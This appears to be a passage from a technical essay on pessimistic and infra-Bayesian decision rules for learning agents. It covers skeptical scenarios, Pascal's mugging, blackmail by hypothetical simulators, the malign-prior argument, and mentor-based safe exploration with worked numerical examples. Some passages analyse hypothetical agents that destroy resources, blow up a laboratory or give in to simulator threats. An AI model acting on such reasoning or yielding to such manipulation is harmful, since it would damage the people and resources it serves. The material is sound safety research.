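Adding a hypothesis to the set can replace one of these problems with another. If the designers add a threat against porridge, the agent stops sticking to porridge and becomes indifferent between foods. If they add a hypothesis under which everything is lost whatever the agent does, the fuel-burning agent has no reason to burn fuel or do anything else.

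### The argument from skeptical scenarios

The argument that a pessimistic agent cannot function has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some disastrous scenario can never be excluded.
2. The agent's decision rule gives that scenario decisive influence.
3. The harm in the scenario depends on what the agent does.
4. Therefore, the agent cannot act well.

The first premise is true of some disasters but not others. Eating toast and surviving refutes the hypothesis that toast kills instantly. Schwarz's scenarios are harder to rule out because they fit all the evidence. Schwarz holds that they deserve negligible credence anyway, which means a Bayesian has to give them a very low probability before seeing any evidence.

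A preference for simplicity is one way to give skeptical scenarios little weight. *A Lower Bound on the Probability of Skeptical Scenarios* explains that a skeptical scenario tends to involve many arbitrary choices, so it takes longer to describe than ordinary physics. But the post also argues that the probability of such scenarios has a lower bound. If a scenario takes 40 more bits to describe than ordinary physics, it starts with about a trillionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and that ratio stays the same for as long as the two make the same predictions.

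An unweighted set makes the second premise true whenever the scenario is the worst case. In a prior mixture, the scenario's weight limits its influence. Since values lie between 0 and 1, a scenario with a weight of one in a trillion can overturn a choice only if the acts differ by about a trillionth or less under the other hypotheses. Schwarz's "negligible credence" therefore protects an agent with a prior mixture but not one with an unweighted set.

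However, many small weights can add up. If a million such scenarios all punish the same act, their combined weight is one in a million. If enough of the prior goes to scenarios that punish pulling lever B, the agent avoids that lever even though no single scenario is likely.

The third premise matters only for a prior mixture, where a scenario that causes the same harm under every act doesn't affect the agent's choice, as with the meteor. In an unweighted set, such a scenario can make all acts tie, so the agent loses its guidance anyway.

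Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires a judgement about how likely the scenario is. If a hidden enemy will seize any unburned fuel, burning it is the right thing to do. People call the agent paralysed because they think the enemy is very unlikely to exist. Unlike an unweighted set, a prior mixture can express that opinion. The argument therefore succeeds against an unweighted set that contains such scenarios, but against a prior mixture only if their combined weight is large enough to matter.

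### Burning energy to starve an enemy

The fuel-burning case comes from the comments on Appel and Kosoy's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). A reader concluded that an agent can limit what Murphy does only by using up resources. A maxmin agent would then have a reason to destroy resources before Murphy could use them. The reader called the result "entropy-bombs".

Appel replied that Murphy is only the minimum in an equation, so burning fuel cannot weaken it. Burning fuel helps only under a hypothesis in which the possible harm depends on how much energy is available.

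Appel then worked through a case with two hypotheses. In the ordinary world, acting normally is worth 1. In the hostile world, an adversary turns all available energy against the agent, so acting normally is worth 0. To keep things simple, let burning the energy be worth $a$ in both worlds. If the ordinary world has weight $w$, the prior mixture gives

$$V_{\text{prior}}(\text{burn})=w\,a+(1-w)\,a=a,\qquad V_{\text{prior}}(\text{act normally})=w\cdot1+(1-w)\cdot0=w.$$

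The agent acts normally if $w>a$. If burning the energy would destroy most of what it cares about, so that $a=0.1$, it acts normally unless it gives the hostile world a weight above 0.9. An agent that assigns no weights to the two hypotheses compares the worst case of burning the energy, which is $a$, with the worst case of acting normally, which is 0, so it burns the energy even if $a=0.001$.

Burning could also have different values in the two worlds. If it is worth $x_0$ in the hostile world and $x_1$ in the ordinary one, the agent acts normally when

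$$w\,(1-x_1)>(1-w)\,x_0 .$$

The left side is the expected loss from an unnecessary precaution, and the right side is the precaution's expected benefit. Suppose the precaution loses little when it is unnecessary and works fairly well when it is needed, with $x_1=0.95$ and $x_0=0.5$. The agent takes it if the hostile world has a weight above about 0.09. If the same precaution hardly works, with $x_0=0.01$, the weight must be above 0.83. People ordinarily decide whether to buy insurance this way, and it would be odd to call that paralysis.

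Appel also expected a real agent to find a better plan, which is to act normally and start burning energy if things begin to go badly. Suppose burning at once is worth 0.5 in either world. Waiting for signs of trouble is worth 1 in the ordinary world, where no signs appear, and 0.3 in the hostile one, where the adversary does some damage first. With $w=0.4$, waiting is worth $0.4+0.6\times0.3=0.58$, so the agent waits. Without that option, it would burn the energy at once, because acting normally throughout is worth only 0.4.

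The unweighted agent still burns the energy at once, because 0.5 is better than 0.3. Waiting also loses its advantage if the adversary strikes without warning, because waiting is then worth 0 in the hostile world.

### The hostile particle

Another commenter on the introduction argued that the problem would appear wherever an agent had a gap in its knowledge. The commenter granted that a very broad set of hypotheses has no influence on the agent. But some sets are narrow enough for the agent to succeed and still broad enough that it has to use resources on an imaginary adversary.

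Suppose the agent understands most of physics, but there is one fundamental particle it does not understand. According to the objection, it will assume that the particle behaves in the most harmful way possible. If someone then processes data from a particle experiment on a badly programmed, insecure computer, the agent will assume that the data have taken over the computer and made it run a hostile superintelligence. The agent might blow up the laboratory in response.

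Kosoy rejected this for the same reason as the worry about strokes: the agent has a prior over laws. Its Knightian uncertainty can grow or shrink as it learns. The critic had also said that such an agent would treat pseudorandom numbers, which a computer generates by a fixed rule, as the work of an adversary. Kosoy replied that, by definition, no efficient algorithm, including an infra-Bayesian agent with limited computing power, can distinguish a pseudorandom sequence from a random one.

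Suppose a particular string of 100 bits would take over the computer. Under one law, the particle's bits are fair coin tosses, and under another, Murphy may choose every bit. Destroying the laboratory is worth 0.7 under both laws. Leaving it alone is worth almost exactly 1 under the fair-coin law and 0 under the Murphy law, since Murphy would produce the dangerous string at once.

The agent therefore leaves the laboratory standing if the fair-coin law has a weight above about 0.7. More data from the particle cannot settle which law is true, because the other law also allows a particle that imitates coin tosses until it attacks. Kosoy is right that the agent doesn't automatically assume hostility, but whether it does so here depends on the prior.

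The objection also depends on an extreme kind of ignorance. Suppose the agent doesn't understand the particle but has a law on which each bit has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 of being 1, whatever came before. Even if Murphy picks the worst probability each time, the chance that any given 100 bits form the dangerous string is at most $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5\times10^{-23}$. The chance that the string appears in any of a billion such stretches is still below one in a trillion. An agent that holds only this law and the fair-coin law would leave the laboratory alone even if it gave the two laws no weights. Murphy can build a hostile superintelligence out of the particle's data only if the law places almost no limit on the bits.

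### Pascal's mugging

The reader who suggested entropy-bombs wondered whether the problem was really Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even 3^^^3, a much smaller number, is a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high. A short program can compute either number, so a simplicity prior gives the threat a very small probability, but not nearly small enough to offset the number of victims. An agent that maximises expected lives saved therefore hands over the money.

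Limiting the possible value prevents a stranger from making any threat work just by naming enough victims. If value lies between 0 and 1, a threat with probability $p$ can lower the expected value of refusing by at most $p$. Suppose handing over five dollars lowers the agent's value by one millionth. The agent will then pay only if the threat's probability is at least about one in a million, however many victims the stranger names.

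A maxmin agent can lose its money even to a mugger who makes a small threat. Suppose a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to scratch the agent's car. Paying leaves the agent with a value of 0.499. Refusing leaves it with 0.5 if the threat is empty and 0.497 if it is sincere. A Bayesian, or an agent with a prior mixture of these two hypotheses, pays only if the probability that the threat is sincere exceeds one third. The maxmin agent holds the hypotheses without weights, so it compares 0.499 with 0.497 and pays, however unlikely the threat is to be sincere. It would pay anyone who threatened harm slightly worse than losing the payment.

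Pessimism makes an agent easy to threaten but protects it against extravagant promises. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, retell a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the mugger has no weapon and offers a reward. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet and thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger will keep his word, so the mugger offers two thousand times the amount. The expected payment is 20 livres, so a Bayesian who cares only about expected money should hand over the wallet. A maxmin agent keeps the wallet, because in the worst case the mugger never comes back.

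If value has no limit, a Bayesian's probabilities must fall quickly enough as the promises grow. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger a probability of $1/(10^6(x+1000))$ of delivering $x$ days of bliss, so the expected gain from any single promise is less than a millionth of a day. The mugger responds that, for every promise of $x$ days he might make, $2^x$ colleagues would silently promise the same, and the expected total no longer converges.

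Pascal solves the problem again by replacing $x$ with $2^x$ in the formula, but he admits that he has no independent reason for the new formula. An agent whose value lies between 0 and 1 doesn't need to adjust its probabilities this way.

### Threats that cancel

Hiller and Hasan's own solution resembles the "many gods" reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. Similarly, Hiller and Hasan let Pascal ignore a tiny chance of a great reward when refusing might bring him any of many similar rewards that nobody has mentioned. *Does this solve Pascal’s Muggings?* proposes a related "Reversal/Inconsistency Test", in which one checks whether the logic that favours an act supports an incompatible act equally well.

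A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause endless suffering if the world were a strangely programmed simulation. Nobody avoids typing it, because not typing it might do the same. The commenter thought the mugger's threat cancels out in the same way, since paying could kill the victims as easily as refusing.

Another commenter replied that the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third answered that someone with such powers wouldn't be an ordinary person, so facts about ordinary people might not apply, while someone without them would have begun the conversation with an outrageous lie. But the mugger's words could still be weak evidence, and even weak evidence is enough to make the weights unequal.

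How much an imbalance matters depends on the stakes. Let $p$ be the weight of the hypothesis that refusing leads to disaster, $m$ the weight of the hypothesis that paying does, and $c$ the ordinary cost of paying. If disaster has a value of 0 and the agent otherwise has 1, less any payment, then

$$V(\text{refuse})-V(\text{pay})=(1-p)-(1-c)(1-m)\approx c-(p-m).$$

With $p=3\times10^{-7}$, $m=10^{-7}$ and $c=10^{-6}$, the threats don't cancel exactly, but the difference is too small to justify paying, so the agent refuses. Approximate cancellation is enough here because the possible loss is limited to 1. If the mugger could threaten a loss of a billion, the same difference would be worth about 200 and the agent would pay, which is why Yudkowsky worried about small differences in probability.

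Hypotheses in a prior mixture can fail to cancel even when nobody has made a threat, because a law that guarantees a reward for only one act discourages all the others. To offset it, the prior must include another law that either guarantees something for those other acts or leaves the outcome of the favoured act unspecified. In an unweighted set, opposite threats never cancel, though they often produce a tie.

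### A simulator who punishes

The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Pascal's mugging* applies the term only when the stakes are very high and the probabilities are very small. Some hypotheses say that a simulator outside the agent's world runs that world on a computer and can reward or punish the agent for its actions. Their probabilities may not be that small. In *Simulation expectation*, Teruji Thomas gives an argument for taking seriously the possibility that we are simulated, but warns that discovering many simulations would not necessarily make it more likely.

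A preference for simplicity may even favour such hypotheses. A program that predicts an agent's observations by describing a whole physical world also has to specify which part of that world produces them. A simulator that is especially interested in one agent might make that agent's observations easy to locate. If this made the program 20 bits shorter, the simulator hypothesis would start with about a million times the weight of an otherwise equally simple rival. The argument is informal, and nobody knows how much shorter the program would be, or whether it would be shorter at all. But it means we cannot assume that a simplicity prior makes every skeptical scenario negligible.

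In a prior mixture, a law under which a simulator may punish any act doesn't affect the choice between acts, and neither does the meteor. A law under which the simulator punishes only those who pull lever B does count against pulling B, but in a balanced prior, another law under which it punishes only those who pull lever A might offset this.

More knowledge could upset this balance. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes the name "metacosmology" for the study of which simple physical laws produce intelligent life, what the resulting minds want and how many resources they have. The results would give a probability distribution over particular simulation hypotheses. An agent that knew nothing about simulators would have little reason to expect them to punish B rather than A, but an agent with a good theory of metacosmology might have one. Kosoy warns that this knowledge could be dangerous to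 have, and that people would need to commit in advance not to give in to blackmail from potential simulators.

A commitment to refuse works against simulators who threaten only agents that would obey. An infra-Bayesian law can describe such a simulator because the law assigns a credal set to each complete policy. Suppose obeying is always worth 0.5, and refusing is worth 1 in the ordinary world. A strategic simulator doesn't punish agents that refuse, so refusing is also worth 1 under its law. Under the law of an unconditional simulator, who punishes every refusal, refusing is worth 0. If that law has weight $u$, refusing is worth $1-u$ overall, and the agent refuses when $u<0.5$. The strategic simulator doesn't deter the agent at any weight. In an unweighted set, the unconditional simulator alone is enough to make the agent obey.

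Kosoy also suggests that designers might use metacosmology to build an "atheist prior", which would exclude simulation hypotheses altogether, but adds that this might be very difficult in practice. Such a prior could also exclude a true hypothesis. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* discusses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's worry that simulators could manipulate an agent with a simplicity prior. The post moves somewhat away from its author's earlier view that if such a prior takes simulators seriously, people should too, so the simulators' influence would not really be an attack. If that earlier view were right, an atheist prior would remove a reasonable belief, and an agent that really was in a simulation could never learn this from any evidence.

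An atheist prior might also fail to remove the threat. The hypothesis that all rewards stop after the first pull of lever B makes the same predictions whether the cause is a simulator or a broken wire. Even if the designers deleted every hypothesis that mentions a simulator, the agent might still refuse to pull B because a broken wire could stop the rewards.

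## Ways to test a feared hypothesis, and what they cost

An agent can lose its fear of lever B only by getting evidence about B, whatever the source of that fear. It must either pull B itself or rely on someone who knows more about the levers.

### Making the agent pull B

A designer can force the agent to experiment. Suppose the agent pulls lever A but switches to B with probability 0.01 each day, and stays with B if B gives a reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, this policy is worth 0.65 under the ordinary hypothesis, compared with 0.5 for always pulling A. Under the punishing hypothesis it is worth 0.25, so the agent loses half the value it would get by always pulling A.

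*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an optimistic agent with a finite list of deterministic environments, one of which is true. The agent picks the environment with the highest value, follows the best policy for it, and picks again when an observation contradicts that environment. With the two levers, the highest value is 0.8 under the ordinary hypothesis and 0.5 under the punishing one, so the agent pulls B on the first day. Like a maxmin agent, it ignores probabilities, so it would pull B even if the ordinary hypothesis had a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

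Sunehag and Hutter proved that this agent eventually acts optimally. Its value can be far below the best available only shortly before an observation refutes its current hypothesis, and each refutation shortens the list of hypotheses. With two hypotheses and $\gamma=0.99$, its value is more than 0.01 below the best available on at most 921 steps.

"Available" means available from the agent's current position. If the punishing hypothesis is true, the agent gets nothing after its first pull of B, but it still counts as optimal because no other policy could get anything from that point. Regret instead compares the agent with a policy that avoided B from the start.

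Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards of this forgiving kind. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\max_{\sigma}V(\sigma,\mu\mid h_t)-V(\pi,\mu\mid h_t)\to 0,$$

where $h_t$ is the history that $\pi$ has produced after $t$ steps. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time tends to zero, which allows the agent to keep exploring as long as it does so less and less often. They noted that an agent that walks into an inescapable hell meets both standards, and thought this unavoidable for learning agents in general environments.

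No deterministic policy is strongly optimal across all deterministic computable environments, under any computable discounting. Suppose that in one environment, action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop playing long runs of "down". A second environment could look the same until then, but afterwards give a reward of 1 forever to any agent that plays "down" for long enough. The agent never does, so it never discovers the higher reward. Weakly optimal policies do exist for the usual discounting, but no computer can run them.

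Random exploration gets around the first obstacle. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed an agent called Inq that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including those with chance events, if its planning horizon is bounded.

### Agents that try everything

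A year later, the same three authors showed what such an agent risks. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved the following:

*Let an agent be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and suppose that its value in the true environment does not approach 1. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.*

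An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring and, each time it does, a fixed, finite plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For weakly optimal agents, the situation must recur in a positive share of all steps. The theorem covers any event, but the relevant one here is the agent's own destruction.

The proof uses the reverse of the punishing hypothesis. If the agent has carried out some plan a thousand times and then given it up, some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the plan's next use, then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, and nothing it has seen rules that environment out, so it must try the plan again. The same argument applies after every later attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is 37%, and 1,000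 attempts about 0.00004.

The condition that value stays away from 1 matters because an agent that already gets almost the maximum reward has little to gain from another attempt. Cohen and colleagues point out that the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this condition.

They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction because, they reason, this would mean a great loss of ability in the real world. The word fits less well when people have made the agent's surroundings safe, which would also satisfy the theorem. But an agent at an ordinary lever that could kill it has no such protection. If the punishing hypothesis about B is true, the agent will pull B sooner or later, however clear the warnings.

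The theorem depends heavily on requiring the agent to do well in every computable environment. A Bayesian agent does not meet this requirement, because it can give up on an experiment. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "forever" and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each $i=0,1,2,\dots$, with $\gamma=0.9$.

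At step 0, the second action has a 1/4 chance of paying off already. Trying it once is worth $0.25+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875$, which is better than 0.5, so the agent should explore. Now suppose it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability of "forever" rises to 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx0.455.$$

The agent never tries the action again, so if the action starts to yield reward at step 200, the agent forgoes half the available reward from then on. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity.

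An agent on its own must therefore either stop experimenting, and risk letting its prior determine its behaviour for good, or keep trying everything, and eventually pull B even when B is a trap.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, a person or program that can choose actions on the agent's behalf. Their agent, Mentee, is an ordinary Bayesian that hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. They proved that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that its probability of handing over control tends to zero.

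Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, each with a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward on average than the mentor and than three agents that explored for themselves, including Inq. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. But Mentee is safe only while the mentor is exploring for it, because a mistaken belief can still lead it into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

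The pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* is also cautious when it acts alone. It plans for the worst case among its most probable hypotheses, taking enough of them for their total weight to exceed a threshold $\beta$. If $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is this leading group, the agent plans to follow the policy that achieves

$$Y=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V(\pi,\nu\mid h).$$

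The agent then decides whether to defer to the mentor instead. It draws one environment and one possible mentor policy at random, according to their current weights, and calculates the value $X$ of following that policy in that environment. It also draws a positive random number $Z$, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2. It defers if $X>Y+Z$, and also if $Y=0$, which means that every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

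Suppose $\beta=0.95$ and the punishing hypothesis has a weight of 0.06, so the agent plans to pull A, with $Y=0.5$. It thinks the mentor is equally likely to always pull B or always pull A. With probability 0.47, it draws the ordinary hypothesis together with the B-pulling mentor. In that case $X=0.8$, and $Z$ is below $X-Y=0.3$ with probability 0.15. The agent therefore defers on about 7% of days. If the mentor then pulls B and receives 0.8, this refutes the punishing hypothesis, and the agent pulls B from then on.

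The test can take much longer if the mentor seldom pulls B. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor pulls B on one day in ten. Copying the mentor in the ordinary world is then worth only 0.53, so the agent defers on 1.4% of days. On average, the mentor first pulls B after about 700 days.

The paper's guarantees assume that the true environment and the mentor's actual policy are both on the agent's countable lists, and that true rewards never fall below some positive number. With probability 1, the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. This happens because each hypothesis either loses its weight or comes to agree with the truth about policies that the agent or mentor keeps following. These results give no rate of learning, and they compare the two policies from the agent's current situation.

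The agent can do better than its mentor. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 0.5, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. The paper argues informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should also beat human mentors at many tasks, since people often overlook patterns that their observations make 99% certain.

### Respecting precedent

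The safety theorem uses the punishing hypothesis. Let $E$ be any event that has not yet happened, such as the first pull of B or an accident that nobody has thought to describe. Let $\mu_E$ be a twin of the true environment $\mu$ that behaves identically until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. The paper includes these twins in the agent's list by admitting every environment that a computer can simulate within certain limits of time and memory.

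Until $E$ happens, both environments give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so the twin's weight stays a fixed fraction $c_E$ of $\mu$'s weight. If the twin's weight exceeds $1-\beta$, the leading group must include it, and any plan that causes $E$ immediately has a worst case of 0. The agent either finds a plan with a better worst case or defers to the mentor.

The weight of $\mu$ can fall through misleading observations, but the chance that it ever drops to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten. This leads to the theorem's bound. With at least the probability

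$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment. Only the mentor may do so. It also follows that, as $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action that the mentor would never take tends to zero.

This protection requires a very high threshold. If $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $c_E=0.001$, then $\beta=0.99999$ guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee requires $\beta=0.9999999$. Events that take longer to describe will usually have a smaller $c_E$ under a prior that favours simplicity, so they need an even higher threshold.

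The theorem's main attraction is that the designers don't have to define what counts as bad. But the agent also avoids good events that have never happened before, so it avoids the first pull of a harmless B for the same reason it avoids the first explosion.

A mentor who acts can offer more protection than a supervisor who only watches for danger. The paper notes that a person may not recognise that a complicated series of actions ends in disaster, yet never carry it out.

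### Which threats the threshold admits

When the ordinary and punishing hypotheses are the only two, a pessimistic agent pulls B without help exactly when the weight $p$ of the punishing hypothesis is below $1-\beta$. At $\beta=0.6$ this limit is 0.4, compared with 0.375 for the Bayesian agent, so the pessimistic agent is less cautious. At $p=0.39$, for example, the pessimistic agent disregards the punishing hypothesis and pulls B, while the Bayesian agent values B at 0.488 and stays with A.

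With many threats, the threshold can include some and exclude others that are equally likely. Suppose the ordinary hypothesis has a weight of 0.9, and each of 100 untried acts has its own punishing hypothesis with a weight of 0.001. Each act would bring a small bonus if safe. With $\beta=0.95$, the leading group contains the ordinary hypothesis and 51 of the threats. A tie-breaking rule must choose which 51, and the agent is willing to try only the 49 acts whose threats are left out.

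If those acts go well, the agent becomes bolder, because each success refutes one threat and raises the weights of the remaining hypotheses in proportion. After 53 successes the ordinary hypothesis has a weight of just over 0.95, so the leading group contains nothing else, and the agent no longer avoids any of the remaining 47 acts. At $\beta=0.999$, however, the leading group contains all 100 threats from the start, so the agent tries none of the acts until the mentor has tried some.

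Now suppose the mentor never pulls B. With $\beta=0.95$ and $p=0.06$, the agent defers once, sees the mentor pull A, and rules out that the mentor always pulls B. It has no further reason to defer, so it pulls A forever. If B is safe, the agent gets 0.3 a day less than it would by pulling B. It still meets the guarantee, because the mentor also gets only 0.5.

The agent also learns nothing about B from the mentor's reluctance to pull it. Its prior treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, so $p$ stays at 0.06 whether the mentor avoids B out of knowledge or habit. If $p$ had been 0.04, the agent would have pulled B on the first day without asking anyone. The outcome depends on $\beta$ and the prior.

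Kosoy's comment that infra-Bayesianism is roughly orthogonal to the problem of traps was a reply to Michael Cohen, one of the paper's authors, who had suggested in a 2020 online discussion that the two of them were thinking along similar lines. Kosoy thought the projects were very different, partly because Cohen's assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list. Cohen accepted that his results need this assumption, but said that the two kinds of agent choose actions in a similar way. He thought he and Kosoy were proving different sorts of theorems about similar objects. Kosoy agreed that there might be some way to merge the two projects.

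A merged agent would still need someone else to pull B, because a law in its leading group that didn't specify B's reward would deter it as much as the punishing hypothesis does.

### An advisor who knows the traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), an earlier and separate work on traps, studies an agent that can delegate any action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and the advisor. In each hypothesis, the advisor never takes an action that reduces the value attainable in the long run, and in every situation it takes a best long-run action with a probability above some $\epsilon$.

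These conditions make the hypothesis about lever B testable. If B is safe, it is the best action, so the advisor pulls it with probability above $\epsilon$. If B is a trap, the advisor never pulls it. So if the advisor pulls B even once, the agent knows that B is safe, even before the reward arrives. Suppose $\epsilon=0.05$ and both hypotheses start with weight 0.5. If the agent delegates 90 times and the advisor pulls A every time, that record would be at most 1% likely if B were safe, so the agent can be about 99% sure that B is a trap without anyone having pulled it.

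Kosoy's algorithm divides time into intervals. At the start of each, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the hypotheses' current weights and adopts the best policy for it. Before taking an action, the agent checks whether every hypothesis still under consideration gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. The agent also permanently discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold.

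For $N$ hypotheses with finitely many states and actions, the agent's regret is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ once $\gamma$ is high enough. The number of delegations grows roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Moving from $\gamma=0.99$ to $\gamma=0.9999$ makes the agent's effective lifespan 100 times longer, divides the regret bound by about 3.2, and multiplies the number of delegations by the same factor. The regret bound also grows slightly faster than $N^{1.5}$, so the guarantee is much weaker for a long list of hypotheses.

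An agent that fell into an avoidable trap would not satisfy this regret bound. Kosoy's agent can also far outperform its advisor. For instance, if every action is safe, the advisor may choose at random, while the agent learns which action is best.

Both advantages depend on the advisor. If the advisor avoids a safe lever B out of habit, the second condition fails and the agent wrongly becomes confident that B is a trap, whereas the pessimistic agent would have kept its original opinion. An advisor who sometimes pulls a dangerous lever violates the first condition and may directly destroy the agent's prospects.

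### A period of supervised learning

An older proposal, made in an online discussion of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, gives an AI system all its help at the start, in a learning phase where an operator overrides its controls and makes it try various actions. An agent that starts with $p=0.5$ would then see lever B give a reward of 0.8, which would rule out the punishing hypothesis. The proposer expected all universal priors to lead to the same behaviour after a long enough phase, but granted that a ridiculous prior would need an extremely long one.

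Another participant asked how the operator would know when to stop. Suppose the agent's prior gives a large weight to a world just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No training phase will test that hypothesis. The participant also doubted that any minimum rate of exploration could be right for every prior. If two theories of physics fit all the data, and an experiment would destroy the universe under one of them, the decision to run it has to depend on how likely that theory is.

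The operator in the lever example also has to know that B is safe. If B is a trap, forcing the agent to pull it causes the damage the agent feared. The phase also cannot refute a hypothesis that B becomes dangerous only after the operator leaves.

A learning phase can still make other methods more effective. If a period of mentor-led actions raises the weight of the true environment from 0.01 to 0.5, the pessimistic agent needs a threshold of only 0.999995 for the same 99% guarantee, so it can disregard threats up to fifty times as likely as those it could disregard before. Cohen and colleagues compare such a period to childhood, when parents try to ensure that a child may break an arm but not a neck.

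### Guarantees from 2025

Kosoy's bound requires a finite number of states, but a surgeon or driver never meets the same situation twice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. Each state is described by $n$ numbers, so the agent can measure how similar two states are. The main assumption is that if the mentor would take an action in one state, taking that action in a very similar state is nearly as good as what the mentor would choose there.

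The agent predicts what action the mentor would take. If the mentor has already shown it that action in a sufficiently similar state, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. It doesn't use rewards.

Plaut and colleagues first showed that the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, shrinks towards zero as the planned number of steps $T$ grows. From this they derived a bound on lost reward. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, both the total regret and the number of questions grow as

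$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

Both therefore become negligible per step in the long run. They measure regret by running the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting state, so an agent that ends up in hell while its mentor reaches heaven has nearly the maximum regret.

The rate of learning depends heavily on $n$. After a million steps, the expression is 0.03 per step for $n=1$ but 0.53 for $n=10$. For $n=10$, it is still 0.28 after a trillion steps. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

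This agent has no prior over punishing hypotheses, so a dogmatic prior can't trap it. It never pulls lever B until the mentor has demonstrated that action in a similar state. If the mentor never does, the agent has no regret by this measure, even if B would have given 0.3 more reward every day. Kosoy's finite setting has a stronger guarantee, because the agent approaches the best possible value even with a mediocre advisor.

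*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can abstain. For each input, the agent either does nothing or commits to a fixed baseline policy that may cause irreparable harm. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm can make its expected regret per step tend to zero, with a bound that depends on how often inputs are far from anything familiar. If every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can do this, because the agent has no safe way to find out where committing would help. An agent that has only pulled lever A is in much the same position when it considers lever B.
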